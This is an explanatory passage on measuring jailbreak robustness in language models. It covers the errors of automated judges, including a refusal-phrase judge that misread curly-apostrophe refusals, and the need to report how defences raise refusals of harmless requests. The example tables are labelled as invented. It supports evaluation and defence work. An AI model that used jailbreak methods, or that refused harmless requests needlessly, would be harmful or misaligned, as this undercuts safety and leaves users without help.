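When the dedicated classifier reports an attack success rate of 40%, the true rate is about 34%. A judge with a recall of 6% would report a success rate of only 3% to 4% for an attack that works half the time. The paper recommends correcting for precision, but this only removes false alarms and doesn't add back the successes the judge missed.

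Precision also falls when adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer. Suppose a judge flags 97% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones. If half the attacks on the original model succeed, the judge flags 53.5% of replies, which is close to the true rate. If only 2% succeed after training, it flags 11.7%, and most of those are false alarms. A developer therefore needs human labels for replies from both models. The labels should cover each type of attack, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges become unreliable when the attack, the model or the data changes.

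A poor judge can reverse a ranking. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models and scored the replies with two judges. The first counted an attack as successful unless the reply was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase. The second was a language model that read the start of each reply.

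| Model | Refusal-phrase judge | Language-model judge, any harmful content | Language-model judge, clearly harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models by the first measure and the second least vulnerable by the next. Much of the difference arises because the refusal list contained only straight apostrophes, so the first judge counted 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals that used curly ones as successful attacks. Removing these from the count of successes lowers the attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

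The study shows that the ranking depends on the judge, but it doesn't establish which ranking is right. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't checked the second judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than that judge did.

### Pairing robustness with ordinary performance

Researchers who report a low attack success rate should also report how the defence affects harmless requests. Niloy and Rahaman report that a reminder in the system prompt cut the attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 50% to 10%, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests the reminder made it refuse. They tested the other defences on ten harmless prompts, and a defence that blocks none of the ten could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 26%.

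Developers of the largest models only partly report clean and robust results together. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 does this well in its test of whether an agent finishes its work without destroying the user's data, because both results come from the same tasks. But there is no result for the same model without adversarial training, so readers can't tell how much that training contributed.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 pairs its attack results with only a leaderboard score for the hardened model, so a reader can't calculate how much performance was lost. Both documents would need results from a control model, or at least an earlier checkpoint, on the same harmless tasks.

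### A model results table

The figures in the next two tables are invented. The first table gives the mean and standard deviation of a classifier's results over the runs that didn't collapse.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 50,000 labelled and 1 million generated pictures | The same |
| Weight updates | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Passes per update, each way | 1 | 11 |
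| Runs (collapsed) | 5 (0) | 5 (1) |
| Checkpoint rule | Best clean accuracy on validation pictures | Best PGD-10 accuracy on validation pictures |
| Clean accuracy | 96.1% ± 0.1 | 90.2% ± 0.2 |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 2.4% ± 0.5 | 82.5% ± 0.3 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 74.1% ± 0.3 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 56.8% ± 0.4 |
| ℓ2 attack, not used in training | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 61.3% ± 0.6 |
| Worst class, clean / 8/255 | 91.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 31.0% |

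A language model needs a third column, for a control model fine-tuned on the same data without attacks.

| | Original | Control | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| Borderline harmless requests answered | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Success of the training attack | 64% | 58% | 3% |
| Success of a new type of attack, adapted to each model | 71% | 69% | 28% |
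| Judge's precision / recall on human-labelled replies | 91% / 88% | 90% / 88% | 72% / 86% |

If a report has no room for all this, it should at least give the clean accuracy of both the robust model and a matched ordinary one, and the robust model's accuracy under a named attack that wasn't used in training, at a stated budget. For a language model, the equivalents are performance on the same harmless tasks before and after training, and the success rate of a fresh attack scored by a judge that people have checked. Without the matched baseline, the loss is unknown, and a reader shouldn't assume it is small.
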